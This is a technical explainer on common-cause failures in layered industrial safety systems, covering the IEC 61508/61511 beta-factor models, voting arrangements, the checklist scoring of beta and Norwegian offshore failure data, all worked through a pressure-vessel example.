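# Independence, common-cause failure and diversity when crediting multiple safety layers

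## Why the failure probabilities of two safeguards cannot simply be multiplied

Engineers who protect chemical plants, reactors and aircraft rarely rely on a single safeguard. They install several, estimate how often each one fails, and multiply the estimates. If two safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, multiplying gives a joint failure rate of one in ten thousand. That calculation is right only if the failure of the first safeguard doesn't make the failure of the second more likely. Real safeguards often stand in the same building, come from the same supplier and depend on the same maintenance crew. This exposes them to common-cause failures, in which two or more components or safeguards fail from one shared cause, so they can fail together far more often than the calculation suggests.

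The nuclear industry took up the problem of common-cause failures early. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling these failures to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, and say that practically every standard on functional safety now requires designers to consider them. (Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when something goes wrong.) Developers of AI systems also stack imperfect safeguards, and anyone who multiplies the failure probabilities of those safeguards is assuming that they fail independently.

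### A vessel and what protects it

In this example, a pump feeds a reacting liquid into a closed steel vessel. The plant's ordinary controls (the basic process control system) measure the pressure and adjust the feed to keep it steady. If those controls fail, the pressure climbs and the vessel may burst, so the owner adds a safety instrumented system (SIS). In the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), an SIS consists of sensors, logic solvers and final elements. Here the sensor measures the pressure, the logic solver (a small dedicated controller) compares it with a limit, and the final element is a valve that shuts off the feed. Closing that valve on high pressure is one safety function. The vessel also has a relief valve, a spring-loaded device that the pressure pushes open without electricity or a signal.

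The SIS works in demand mode, which means that it acts only when the pressure rises too high. A feed valve that has seized open looks just like a working one until somebody tests it or the SIS needs to close it. The usual measure of the system's quality is therefore the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that it does not work when needed. Suppose hidden dangerous faults arise in the SIS at a rate of 0.02 a year, and technicians test it once a year. A fault that arises at a random moment stays hidden for half a year on average, so the SIS is out of action for 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 of the time, which makes its PFD 0.01.

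The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure on demand (PFD), so a safety instrumented system (SIS) with a PFD of 0.01 has a factor of 100. The SIS prevents overpressure in 99 of every 100 failures of the controls, all of which would otherwise lead to it. The credit for a safeguard is the risk reduction that an analysis may claim for it. IEC 61511 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one below.

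| SIL | PFD in demand mode | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A value on a boundary falls in the lower level, so the SIS with a PFD of exactly 0.01 reaches SIL 1. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes single SIL 4 functions as rare in the process industry and says designers should avoid them where reasonably possible, because that level of performance is so hard to achieve and maintain over the life of a plant.

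The SIL scale belongs to two standards of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 covers safety systems that use electrical, electronic or programmable equipment in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants such as refineries and chemical works. As of December 2026, both are in their second edition. IEC (2010) published the second edition of IEC 61508 in April 2010. Voting on the final text of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, but the project is still listed as in development. *Standards Development*, from the 61508 Association, an industry group whose members help revise the standard, puts publication in early 2027. The new edition adds requirements on common-cause failures in IEC's Part 2 (2026) and new ways of estimating their share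 in IEC's Part 6 (2026). No third edition of IEC 61511 has appeared. The package IEC sells as *Functional safety* (2026) bundles existing parts, and its Part 1 is still the 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment.

### Redundant channels and separate layers

An owner can improve a SIS by adding redundant parts, either identical or deliberately different. In M-out-of-N (MooN) voting, any M of the N channels are enough to carry out the safety function. With two pressure sensors in a 1oo2 arrangement, either can shut the feed. The pair misses a pressure rise only if both fail, but a false reading from either one stops production. In a 2oo2 arrangement, both must agree, which reduces false shutdowns but weakens the protection, since one dead sensor disables it. A common compromise is 2oo3, in which any two of three sensors can shut the feed, so a single faulty sensor can neither block a shutdown nor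 cause one.

Extra sensors don't help if the valve sticks. The SIS needs its sensors, logic solver and valve all to work, so their PFDs roughly add up. If the sensors contribute 0.003, the logic solver 0.0005 and the valve 0.0065, even perfect sensors would only reduce the total PFD from 0.01 to 0.007.

Redundant sensors that feed one logic solver are part of a single safeguard, the safety instrumented system (SIS), and the analyst claims one probability of failure on demand (PFD) for the whole system. The relief valve is a second safeguard, or layer, that can protect the vessel even if the whole SIS fails. It has its own PFD, and the analyst multiplies the two.

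Failure probabilities are thus multiplied twice, once among the channels inside the SIS and again between the SIS and the relief valve. The definitions in IEC 61511 assume independence in both cases. A MooN system has N "independent channels", and a protection layer is any "independent mechanism" that reduces risk. Two separate boxes on a wiring diagram are no evidence that the components they represent are independent, so later editions of the standards give detailed criteria for independence.

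### What the multiplication leaves out

Let A be the event that the SIS fails when the pressure rises, and B the event that the relief valve fails on the same occasion. Probability theory gives the chance of losing both without any assumption about how they are related:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is the probability that the relief valve fails given that the SIS has failed. The common shortcut P(A) × P(B) replaces it with the relief valve's overall PFD. The two calculations agree only when A and B are independent, meaning that failure of the SIS does not change the probability that the relief valve fails.

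If a safety instrumented system (SIS) and a relief valve each have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 and fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, a risk reduction factor of 10,000. But if the relief valve fails in 10% of the cases where the SIS fails, the probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 and the factor drops to 1,000, a loss equivalent to one safety integrity level (SIL).

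The relief valve considered alone is no worse than before, as a count over 10,000 demands makes plain.

| In 10,000 demands | Independent | With the 10% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SIS fails | 100 | 100 |
| Relief valve fails | 100 | 100 |
| Both fail | 1 | 10 |

The two columns differ only in the last row. Technicians who test the SIS and the relief valve in different weeks and record the results separately will get the same two PFDs in either case, so these tests cannot show which column describes the plant. The owner cannot wait for operating experience to show it either, because if the pressure gets out of control once in ten years, 10,000 demands would take 100,000 years.

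Even a small proportion of shared failures can make the product of two failure probabilities too low. Suppose a safety instrumented system (SIS) and a relief valve each have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01. If 1% of the SIS's failures come from a cause that also disables the relief valve, the chance of losing both roughly doubles, from 0.0001 to 0.0002. For redundant components, the beta factor expresses this shared proportion as a fraction. Adding a third safeguard may not help much. Three independent safeguards with a PFD of 0.01 would all fail together one time in a million. But if 10% of SIS failures come from a cause that disables both other safeguards, the chance of losing all three is at least 0.001, a thousand times higher. Reducing the faults that affect only one safeguard does not lower this minimum.

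A note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text of IEC 61511 allows designers to meet a need for SIL 3 with a SIL 2 system and a SIL 1 system together, because risk reduction factors of at least 100 and 10 multiply to at least 1,000. The same document requires an assessment of whether dependent failures between the layers are rare enough for the combined factor to hold. Without that assessment, the multiplication does not show that the two systems together meet the SIL 3 requirement.

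Testing two safeguards on the same day can make their failures dependent, because both are least likely to have a hidden fault just after a test and most likely to have one just before the next. This happens even in a 1oo2 pair with no shared causes of failure, for which the formula in Rausand and Lundteigen is (λτ)²/3, where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous faults in each channel and τ is the time between tests. Multiplying the two average PFDs, each λτ/2, would give (λτ)²/4. With the figures used for the SIS, λτ is 0.02, so the true result is about 0.00013 instead of 0.0001. Testing the channels half a year apart would reduce it to about 0.00008. The correction is small next to the tenfold loss above.

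Dependence can also make a second failure less likely. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* gives the example of two machines that expose each other to heat or vibration. When one fails and stops, the other runs in easier conditions and is less likely to fail. In risk analysis, such cases are less common than those in which one failure makes another more likely.

### How one cause reaches several safeguards

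IEC 61511 defines a dependent failure as one whose probability is not the simple product of the probabilities of the individual events that caused it. Dependent failures include common-cause failures and cascades. In a cascade, the first item to fail shifts its load to its neighbours, so their failures result from the first rather than from a shared cause. Writers draw these distinctions differently, and Rausand and Lundteigen report that common-cause failure still has no generally accepted definition after almost five decades of analysis. The definitions in the two IEC standards concern separate channels of one system, but a single cause can also defeat several safeguards at once, which is more dangerous for the vessel.

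A systematic failure results from an error in a specification, a design, a program or a maintenance procedure. Suppose an engineer sets the shutdown limit at 20 bar for a vessel that bursts at 18. The SIS will then fail on every overpressure demand. Replacing a worn part will not fix this, and neither will using three controllers in a 2oo3 arrangement, since all three have the same limit. Random hardware failures come from wear and other decay, and although nobody can predict when each will occur, engineers can measure their rate over many devices. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, no such statistics exist for systematic failures, because nobody can easily predict the events that lead to them. A PFD calculated from hardware failure rates therefore leaves out systematic failures, which identical copies will share.

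A failure can be both systematic and common-cause, but it need not be both. A design error in a vessel's only relief valve causes a systematic failure but not a common-cause one, because it disables only one device. A flood that disables two controllers is a common cause even if both were built correctly.

Rausand splits a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several items failed from that cause. If two pressure sensors on the vessel read the pressure through the same short pipe, and solids from the liquid plug that pipe, the solids are the root cause and the shared pipe is the coupling factor. If a technician calibrates both sensors against a faulty gauge, the gauge is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that the same person used it on both sensors.

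Filtering out the solids makes each sensor more reliable, so both single and joint failures become rarer. Giving each sensor its own pipe, or sending a different technician with a different gauge to the second sensor, reduces only joint failures; each sensor remains as likely to fail as before. An owner who looks only at individual PFDs will therefore see no benefit from separate pipes, though they may reduce risk more than a better sensor would.

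Analysts find coupling factors by looking for similarities between items. Two items may have the same design, so that both drift in the same direction when they get hot. They may run the same software. They may be in the same room when a fire breaks out, or come from the same supplier's bad batch. The same crew may have installed both, or may maintain both using the same mistaken procedure.

Safeguards that look entirely different can still fail from the same cause. The vessel's electronic SIS and its spring-and-disc relief valve share no parts, but both are in contact with the same liquid. IEC 61511 includes a question for designers about whether the plugging that blocks relief valves can also block the SIS sensors. If it can, one sticky batch may disable both safeguards, which would physically explain the 10% overlap in the example.

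A safeguard's failure can also share a cause with the event that calls on it. Suppose the ordinary controls and the SIS use the same model of pressure sensor, and a defect makes it read low. The controls then let the pressure rise, which creates a demand on the SIS, but the SIS does not detect the high pressure. Its PFD of 0.01 was an average over all demands, and it is nearly certain to fail on this one. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns of this case and adds that analysts may miss it in the first hazard study because nobody has chosen the equipment yet. They have to check for it again once the design is complete.

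Failures from a shared cause can occur at different times. Rausand describes a room of gas detectors in which the humidity rises. Every detector becomes more likely to fail, but the failures may be far apart in time. Unlike in a fire or flood, a maintenance crew that tests often enough can find the first failed detector, investigate why it failed, and correct the humidity before the others fail.

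## The beta factor and the redundancy lost to shared causes

A PFD calculation has to quantify the effect of shared causes, and Rausand and Lundteigen describe two ways to do this. If analysts have data on a specific cause, such as the loss of a common power supply, they can enter it in the calculation as an event with its own probability. They cover all the remaining causes with a single parameter, usually the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call it the de facto model and attribute its popularity to its inclusion in IEC 61508.

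### Splitting the failure rate

Let λ be the rate at which one channel fails. The beta factor β divides that rate into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The term (1 − β)λ is the rate of failures that affect one channel alone, and βλ is the rate of failures from shared causes. In this model, every shared-cause failure disables all the redundant channels at once, so β is also the probability that a failure found in one channel has disabled the others.

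The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) includes an example with two identical shutdown valves in a 1oo2 arrangement, so either can stop the flow. Each valve, including its actuator and solenoid, develops 2.1 hidden dangerous faults per million hours, or about one every 54 years. With a β of 10%, one in ten of these faults disables both valves, and the rest disable only one.

A valve can also have dangerous faults that automatic self-tests reveal at once. IEC 61508 gives these detected faults their own rate, λDD, and their own shared fraction, βD. Undetected faults have the rate λDU and the fraction β. The two fractions may differ because, if the shared cause acts slowly, as humidity does, an alarm on one channel can give the crew time to protect the others. For the logic solver in the same example, the 61508 Association uses a β of 2% and a βD of 1%. For the valves, it uses 10%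 for both.

### From one valve to a pair

The calculation starts with one valve. A hidden fault lasts half the test interval τ on average, plus the mean repair time (MRT) once a test has found it. A detected fault lasts only for the mean time to restoration (MTTR). Weighting the two durations by how often each kind of fault occurs gives the valve's mean downtime, for which IEC 61508 uses the symbol tCE:

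tCE = (λDU/λD)(τ/2 + MRT) + (λDD/λD)MTTR

Here λD is the total dangerous rate, λDU + λDD. The PFD of one valve is λD × tCE.

In *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, Lundteigen and Rausand derive the pair's failure rate, before shared causes are included. Either valve may fail first, so first failures occur at a rate of 2λD. Each lasts for tCE, so exactly one valve is down for a fraction 2λD × tCE of the time. During that time the other valve fails at a rate of λD, so the pair fails at a rate of 2λD² × tCE.

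Both valves are then down together for a mean time tGE, which has the same form as tCE but with τ/3 in place of τ/2. If two hidden faults arise at random moments in the same year, the later one occurs, on average, two thirds of the way through, so a third of the year remains before the test. Multiplying the rate by this time gives 2λD² × tCE × tGE. With only hidden faults and instant repairs, that reduces to (λτ)²/3, the formula for a 1oo2 pair given earlier.

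Shared causes require two changes. The squared rate must include only the failures that affect one valve alone. The shared failures then enter as a separate addition, as if the pair were a single valve, with τ/2 again because both valves fail at the same random moment. The full formula in Part 6 of IEC 61508 is:

PFD(1oo2) = 2[(1 − βD)λDD + (1 − β)λDU]² × tCE × tGE + βD × λDD × MTTR + β × λDU × (τ/2 + MRT)

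The valves have a λDU of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ and a λDD of 0.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, so 84% of dangerous faults are hidden. Technicians test them once a year (8,760 hours), and repairs take 120 hours.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean downtime of one valve, tCE | 0.84 × (4,380 + 120) + 0.16 × 120 | 3,799 hours |
| Mean downtime of the pair, tGE | 0.84 × (2,920 + 120) + 0.16 × 120 | 2,573 hours |
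| PFD of one valve | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 3,799 | 0.0095 |
| Pair: separate failures | 2 × (0.9 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁶)² × 3,799 × 2,573 | 0.000099 |
| Pair: shared detected failures | 0.1 × 0.4 × 10⁻⁶ × 120 | 0.000005 |
| Pair: shared hidden failures | 0.1 × 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 4,500 | 0.000945 |
| PFD of the pair | Sum of the three rows above | 0.00105 |

With β and βD at zero, the pair's PFD would be 0.00012, and adding the second valve would reduce the PFD by a factor of 78. With 10% shared failures, the reduction is only ninefold. Shared failures account for 91% of the pair's PFD, and nearly all of that share comes from hidden faults. If the valves were the whole safety system, a single valve and a pair with shared failures would both fall in the SIL 2 band, while two fully independent valves would reach SIL 3.

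### The floor that β sets

When β and βD are equal, shared causes contribute β times the PFD of a single valve, here 0.1 × 0.0095 = 0.00095. Extra valves do not reduce this contribution, so redundancy can lower the PFD of a single valve by a factor of at most 1/β, which is ten when β is 10%.

A third identical valve, with any one of the three able to stop the flow, makes this plain. All three must now fail separately within the same period, and the last of three random faults leaves only a quarter of the test interval on average. The separate part falls from 0.000099 to 0.0000013, but the total only drops from 0.00105 to 0.00095. The same formulas give these results for other values of β:

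| β and βD | PFD of two valves | PFD of three valves | Shared failures as a share of the pair's PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00012 | 0.0000018 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.00021 | 0.000097 | 44% |
| 5% | 0.00059 | 0.00048 | 81% |
| 10% | 0.00105 | 0.00095 | 91% |
| 20% | 0.00198 | 0.00190 | 96% |

Even when β is 1%, shared failures account for almost half of the pair's PFD. At 10%, halving β reduces the PFD by 44%, while adding a third valve reduces it by 9%. Because the result depends so heavily on β, the source of its value matters. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) suggests values of 11% to 20%, based on plant records.

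The owner can lower the floor without changing β, either by using more reliable valves or by changing the test schedule. Valves that fail half as often halve the floor. In the formulas of the 61508 Association's *Reliability*, spreading the yearly tests of two channels evenly halves the contribution of shared hidden failures, because one channel is tested every six months. This works only if the crew, on finding a fault in one valve, tests the other immediately instead of waiting for its scheduled test.

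Poor tests raise the lower limit that shared failures set on the pair's PFD. Suppose the yearly test closes each valve but doesn't check whether it leaks when shut. The 61508 Association estimates from failure data that such a test finds 85% of the hidden dangerous faults. The rest remain until somebody renews the valve. With renewal every ten years, the pair's PFD rises from 0.00105 to 0.0027, and about four fifths of it still comes from shared failures, which can leave both valves leaking for years.

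### Multipliers for other voting arrangements

A 2oo3 arrangement fails when any two of its three channels fail. Three pairs can do this, so the separate part of the PFD is three times that of a 1oo2 arrangement. The shared part is the same for both, because in the plain beta-factor model a shared cause disables every channel, however many the arrangement needs.

In practice, shared causes often disable only some of the channels. If bad calibration disables two sensors out of three, a 1oo3 arrangement still works but a 2oo3 arrangement doesn't. Part 6 of IEC 61508 therefore includes a table of multipliers that adjust the β for a 1oo2 pair to other voting arrangements. The multiplier for 2oo3 is 1.5.

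The 61508 Association applies this to three pressure sensors that vote 2oo3 in the same safety function as the valves. Raising β from 10% to 15% increases the sensors' PFD from 0.00024 to 0.00034. When the same multiplier is also applied to the logic solver's input modules, the risk reduction factor of the whole function drops only from 777 to 717, because the valves contribute most of the function's PFD.

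The Norwegian petroleum industry widely uses a different set of multipliers, from a method known as PDS (a Norwegian acronym for the reliability of computer-based safety systems). *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010) presents the method's treatment of common-cause failures as a way to overcome weaknesses in the IEC standards. In PDS, β applies only to a pair of components and is the fraction of one component's failures that also disable the other. Another parameter, β₂, is the probability that a shared cause that has disabled two components also disables a third.

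Let Q be the PFD of one channel. The probability that a shared cause disables all three channels is β₂ × β × Q. The probability that it disables one particular pair and spares the third is (1 − β₂) × β × Q, and there are three such pairs. A 1oo3 arrangement fails only in the triple case. A 2oo3 arrangement fails in all of them, which adds up to (3 − 2β₂) × β × Q. The 2013 version of PDS sets β₂ at 0.5, so the multiplier on β is 0.5 for 1oo3 and 2.0 for 2oo3. Rausand and Lundteigen list the values for larger groups, of which these are a part:

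| Channels needed | 2 installed | 3 installed | 4 installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | – | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | – | – | 2.8 |

With the PDS multiplier, a third valve would cut the PFD by more than half, from 0.00105 to about 0.00048. The reduction would be only 9% in the plain model and 68-fold under full independence. The value of a third channel therefore depends on how often a shared cause that disables two channels spares the third. The PDS estimate, half the time, comes from expert judgement. For the three pressure sensors, the PDS multiplier gives a PFD of about 0.00046, roughly twice the plain beta-factor result for the same failure rates and β.

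### Models that count partial failures

Nuclear analysts have developed models that estimate partial failures from records. Suppose the records for many groups of three identical valves contain 100 failure events. One valve failed in 90 of them, two failed together in seven, and all three failed together in three. That makes 113 valve failures, of which 23 were shared.

In the alpha-factor model, the parameters are the fractions of events that involve one, two or three valves, here 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The multiple Greek letter model expresses the same information as a chain of conditional probabilities. Its β is the probability that a valve's failure is shared with at least one other valve, 23/113 or 0.20. Its γ is the probability that a shared failure involves all three, 9/23 or 0.39. Larger groups need more letters. Either set of parameters gives a shared contribution of 0.27Q for 2oo3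 and 0.08Q for 1oo3. A plain beta factor from the same records would give 0.20Q for both, which is too low for 2oo3 and two and a half times the correct value for 1oo3.

The alpha factors are easier to estimate because, as Rausand shows, an analyst only has to count the events of each size and know the total failure probability of one item. But a single plant may well have recorded no triple failures, which does not show that they can't happen. The most recent work on the method is Torabi and Čepin's *An extension to the Alpha Factor method*.

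William Vesely's binomial failure rate model of 1977 instead represents shared causes as shocks, such as power surges, that strike the whole group at random with a rate ν. Each channel fails in a shock with probability p, independently of the others. In an example by Rausand and Lundteigen, shocks come at 10 per million hours and p is 0.2. A shock disables all three channels with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, and at least two of them with probability 0.104. The contribution of shocks is therefore 13 times higher for 2oo3 than for 1oo3. With separate failures included, the PFD is 0.0065 for 2oo3 and 0.00037 for 1oo3.

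The model can describe shocks of different severity through p, but estimating ν requires a record of every shock, including those that damaged nothing. The model also assumes that channels respond to a shock independently, so when p is 0.2, each added channel cuts the chance of losing them all by a factor of five. A fire that destroys the whole cabinet disables every channel in it, however many there are, so the model can make large groups look safer than they are.

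| Model | Parameters for three channels | Shared failures it can represent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta factor | β | All channels only | Needs a multiplier to distinguish voting arrangements |
| PDS | β, β₂ | Two or three channels | β₂ comes from expert judgement |
| Multiple Greek letter | β, γ | Two or three channels | Records of multiple failures are rare |
| Alpha factor | α₁, α₂, α₃ | Two or three channels | Records of multiple failures are rare |
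| Binomial shock | ν, p | Any number of channels, including none | Harmless shocks leave no record |

For a 1oo2 pair, the choice between the beta-factor model and one with more parameters hardly matters, because any shared failure must involve both channels. The extra parameters are worthwhile for larger groups if there is enough data to estimate them.

### Where the beta factor breaks down

Rausand criticises how analysts use β to represent improvements. They normally keep the total failure rate λ fixed, so lowering β turns shared failures into separate ones. This is correct when the owner breaks a coupling, for example by giving the sensors separate pipes, but wrong when the owner removes the cause, because the shared failures then disappear. The C-factor model, a variant, avoids the problem by expressing shared failures as a fraction of the separate ones. For the valve pair the error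 is small. Eliminating all the shared failures gives a PFD of 0.00012 if λ stays fixed and 0.00010 if it falls.

The beta factor is harder to apply to channels that differ, because β is a fraction of one failure rate and a pair such as a mechanical switch and an electronic transmitter has two. Rausand and Lundteigen describe the common workaround of using the geometric mean of the rates, and warn that it can give unrealistic results unless the rates are similar. If one channel fails 1,000 times as often as the other, the geometric mean is about 32 times the better channel's rate. A β of 10% then implies that shared failures occur about three times as often as the better channel fails from all causes, which is impossible.

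*An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis* (Nero, 2025), a preprint released in 2026, proposes a separate β for each channel. In the main example, a shared event disables a mechanical switch with probability 0.04, a digital transmitter with probability 0.08 and an analogue sensor with probability 0.05. The combinations in which at least two fail have a total probability of 0.0089, 4% less than if all three devices had the average probability. The inputs are synthetic, so the example demonstrates the arithmetic, not how real sensors behave.

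A deeper problem with the proposal is that Nero estimates each β as the fraction of a channel's failures that come from shared causes, but then uses it as the probability that the channel fails when a shared event occurs. If 5% of a channel's failures are shared, then in each of those cases another channel has failed too, so multiplying 5% by 5% brings back the independence assumption that the beta factor was meant to remove. For three identical channels voting 2oo3 with a β of 5%, the method gives a shared contribution of 0.022Q, against 0.075Q with the IEC multiplier. A designer who used it would claim more than three times as much protection from shared causes as the standard's procedure supports. Nero warns that the method is not approved under IEC 61508.

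When safety devices share equipment, the analyst should ideally model that equipment as a separate component on which they all depend. Hauge and colleagues describe a plant where several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. One hydraulic unit powered all of these valves. A crew had recently overhauled it, probably leaving air in the lines. The unit's reliability does not depend on how often valves stick, so a fraction of the valves' failure rate cannot represent it.

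Systematic faults are the most serious omission. The method in Part 6 of IEC (2010) covers "hardware-related common cause failures", and its shared term is proportional to a hardware failure rate. If three controllers share the mistaken 20-bar limit described earlier, replacing them with hardware that fails a tenth as often would cut the calculated shared failures tenfold, but the vessel would be no better protected. Yearly tests wouldn't reveal the mistake either if the technicians check that the controllers trip at 20 bar. The same applies to a software fault. PDS includes software and human errors in its estimates, but it still needs a rate for them, and nobody can calculate that rate from records of errors that haven't been discovered.

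## Estimating the beta factor, and what plant records show

The calculation for the two valves used an assumed value of β. Before a plant is built, its designer has no failures to count, so Annex D of IEC 61508 Part 6 provides a checklist for estimating β. The 2010 edition has 37 yes-or-no questions, which Rausand and Lundteigen list in eight groups, from the separation of cables to the training of staff. Each question concerns one defence against shared failures. Each yes adds points, and a higher total gives a lower β. Designers score the sensors, the logic solver and the valves separately, because a controller in a cool, dry room and a sensor on an outdoor pipe are exposed to different threats.

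The scores used here come from a draft of the first edition, IEC (1997). The draft has 39 questions, eleven of them in the diversity group. The 2010 edition has nine in that group, and the other seven groups are the same size in both.

### How points become a β

A yes answer can earn points in two columns, X and Y. The X column is for defences that work better when the equipment tests itself. For example, if the fan that cools two controllers fails, the second may overheat tens of minutes after the first, which gives a frequent self-test time to shut the plant down. Differences between the channels lengthen that delay, so their points go mostly into X. Training the maintenance staff earns points mostly in Y, because self-tests add little to its effect.

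The designer then calculates two totals:

S = X + Y, which gives β for hidden failures

S_D = X(Z + 1) + Y, which gives β_D for failures that self-tests detect

Z ranges from 0 to 2, depending on how many faults the self-tests find and how often the tests run. For sensors and valves, a Z of 2 requires tests that find at least 99% of faults and run at least every two hours. A table converts each total into a percentage.

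| Total score | β for sensors or valves | β for the logic solver |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45 | 10% | 5% |
| 45 to 70 | 5% | 2% |
| 70 to 120 | 2% | 1% |
| 120 or above | 1% | 0.5% |

In the draft, X and Y add up to at most 100, so the bottom row cannot apply to hidden failures. The β for a pair of sensors or valves is therefore at least 2%.

A designer may use a Z above zero only if the plant shuts down, or the crew deals with the fault, before the shared cause can disable the other channels. IEC acknowledges in the draft that process plants can seldom shut down for such a fault. Hauge and colleagues found that some detected failures in the plant records they reviewed went unrepaired for several weeks, so a designer who assumes a prompt response may claim a reduction that is not achieved in practice.

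### Scoring an identical pair and a diverse pair

Suppose, for example, that either of two pressure sensors on the vessel can shut off the feed. They are the same model, their signal cables share a tray, their electronics share a circuit board, and one technician maintains both on the same day. The site is otherwise well run. The sensors have a long record in similar conditions and have passed environmental tests, the owner analyses every field failure, and the maintenance staff know what common-cause failures are.

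Suppose the owner replaces one of the two pressure sensors with a temperature sensor from another manufacturer, assuming the reaction always heats up when the pressure rises. Each sensor gets its own cable route, circuit board and cabinet, and different people commission and maintain each one.

| Group of questions | Maximum | Identical pair | Diverse, separated pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 10 | 0 | 10 |
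| Diversity and redundancy | 20 | 0 | 17.5 |
| Complexity, design and experience | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Assessment and feedback | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Procedures | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Competence and training | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Environmental control | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Environmental testing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total (X + Y) | 100 | 51 | 78.5 |
| β for hidden failures | | 5% | 2% |

Separation and diversity together reduce β from 5% to 2%, but either one alone leaves it at 5%. The pair scores 61 with separation only and 68.5 with diversity only, and both totals fall in the same band as 51. The question about environmental testing is worth 20 points, more than the diverse pair scores for diversity. IEC strongly recommends that every group contribute at least a twentieth of the total. The identical pair does not meet this recommendation because it scores zero in two groups.

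Using a different manufacturer earns 5.5 points if the product is "not re-badged", because a competitor's sensor sold under a new label would have the same design faults. Pairing a digital device with an analogue one, or using different technology, also earns 5.5 points, but a pair that meets all three descriptions still earns only 5.5. In the example, changing only the manufacturer would raise the score from 51 to 56.5 and leave β at 5%, but at a plant that started with 40 points, the same change would halve β from 10% to 5%.

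For logic solvers, the draft awards no points just for using different manufacturers. Two programmable controllers from separate companies could earn 2 points if their designers did not communicate. Pairing a programmable controller with a relay system earns 7 points.

In IEC's worked example, a diverse pair of controllers scores 59 and an identical pair scores 44.5. By the conversion table, the identical pair should have a β of 5%, and half a point more would lower it to 2%. The example nevertheless gives both pairs a β of 2%.

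### Where the scores come from

IEC wrote in the draft that it knew of no data on hardware-related common-cause failures for calibrating the method, so the scores are based on engineering judgement. They derive partly from a checklist that R. A. Humphreys published in 1987, which rates eight factors on a five-step scale. Rausand and Lundteigen reproduce its weights. The resulting β ranges from 0.1% with the best rating on every factor to 30% with the worst. Procedures and training account for about 30% of the maximum weight in Humphreys's checklist, but only 20 of the 100 points in IEC's method.

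Experts who score the same defences can disagree about their relative value. *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, in the engineering handbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, is a rival to the checklist in IEC's draft. Across its two columns, programmable channels in separate rooms or buildings can earn up to 160 points, and an electronic channel paired with a mechanical or pneumatic one can earn up to 125. In IEC's draft, separate circuit boards and cabinets earn 7 points, and so do different electrical technologies. BETAPLUS also allows partial scores, so a half-implemented defence need not be marked yes or no.

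Rausand and Lundteigen add that even designers struggle to answer some of IEC's questions, such as whether all components are "conservatively rated". They also question the high credit for diversity, since some industries avoid it for fear of complexity and maintenance errors. Hauge and colleagues explain that technicians get less practice on each kind of device when a plant has more kinds. They consider diversity more useful for level measurement, where changing liquid densities can make any one method fail, than for valves or pressure transmitters.

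The low percentages also depend on work outside the checklist. IEC explains that its upper values are lower than engineers would normally use because following the rest of the standard should already have reduced systematic failures. Maintenance records can show whether it has done so at a given plant.

### Shared failures on six Norwegian installations

Hauge and colleagues at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, examined about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, covering three to four years of operation. For each installation, they met with the operator's automation, mechanical and process specialists for three to five days and classified every failure as safe, dangerous but detected, or dangerous and hidden. They excluded notifications of problems that did not affect the equipment's main function.

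The team counted hidden failures as common-cause if similar components had failed from the same root cause and the crew had found the failures in the same test or at the same time, even if the components belonged to different safety functions. If a mistake could have disabled several devices but disabled only one, the team recorded it as a potential common-cause failure and left it out of β.

The table gives results for valves and transmitters, which are sensors that send their readings to a controller. The last column shows the values designers would have taken from the 2013 PDS method handbook.

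| Equipment | Number installed | Hidden dangerous failures | Shared failures (events) | Suggested β | Handbook β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 1,120 | 279 | 68 (12) | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 228 | 73 | 17 (4) | 12% | 5% |
| Pressure relief valves | 2,356 | 148 | 32 (11) | 11% | 5% |
| Level transmitters | 346 | 54 | 13 (3) | 15% | 6% |
| Pressure transmitters | 917 | 44 | 13 (4) | 15% | 6% |
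| Temperature and flow transmitters | 483 | 14 | 6 (2) | 15% | 6% |

The suggested value is 15% for fire and gas detectors, up from 7%, and 20% for fire dampers, up from 5%. The team left out logic solvers because the installations' labelling did not allow them to be counted, so the study provides no evidence for the β of 1% to 2% that designers commonly use for logic. For valves and transmitters, *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) assumes 10%, which is much closer to the records than the old handbook's values were.

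With the failure rates used earlier for the valve pair, raising β from 5% to 12% doubles the PFD from 0.00059 to 0.0012. If the valves were the whole safety system, the system would drop from SIL 3 to SIL 2 without any change to the equipment.

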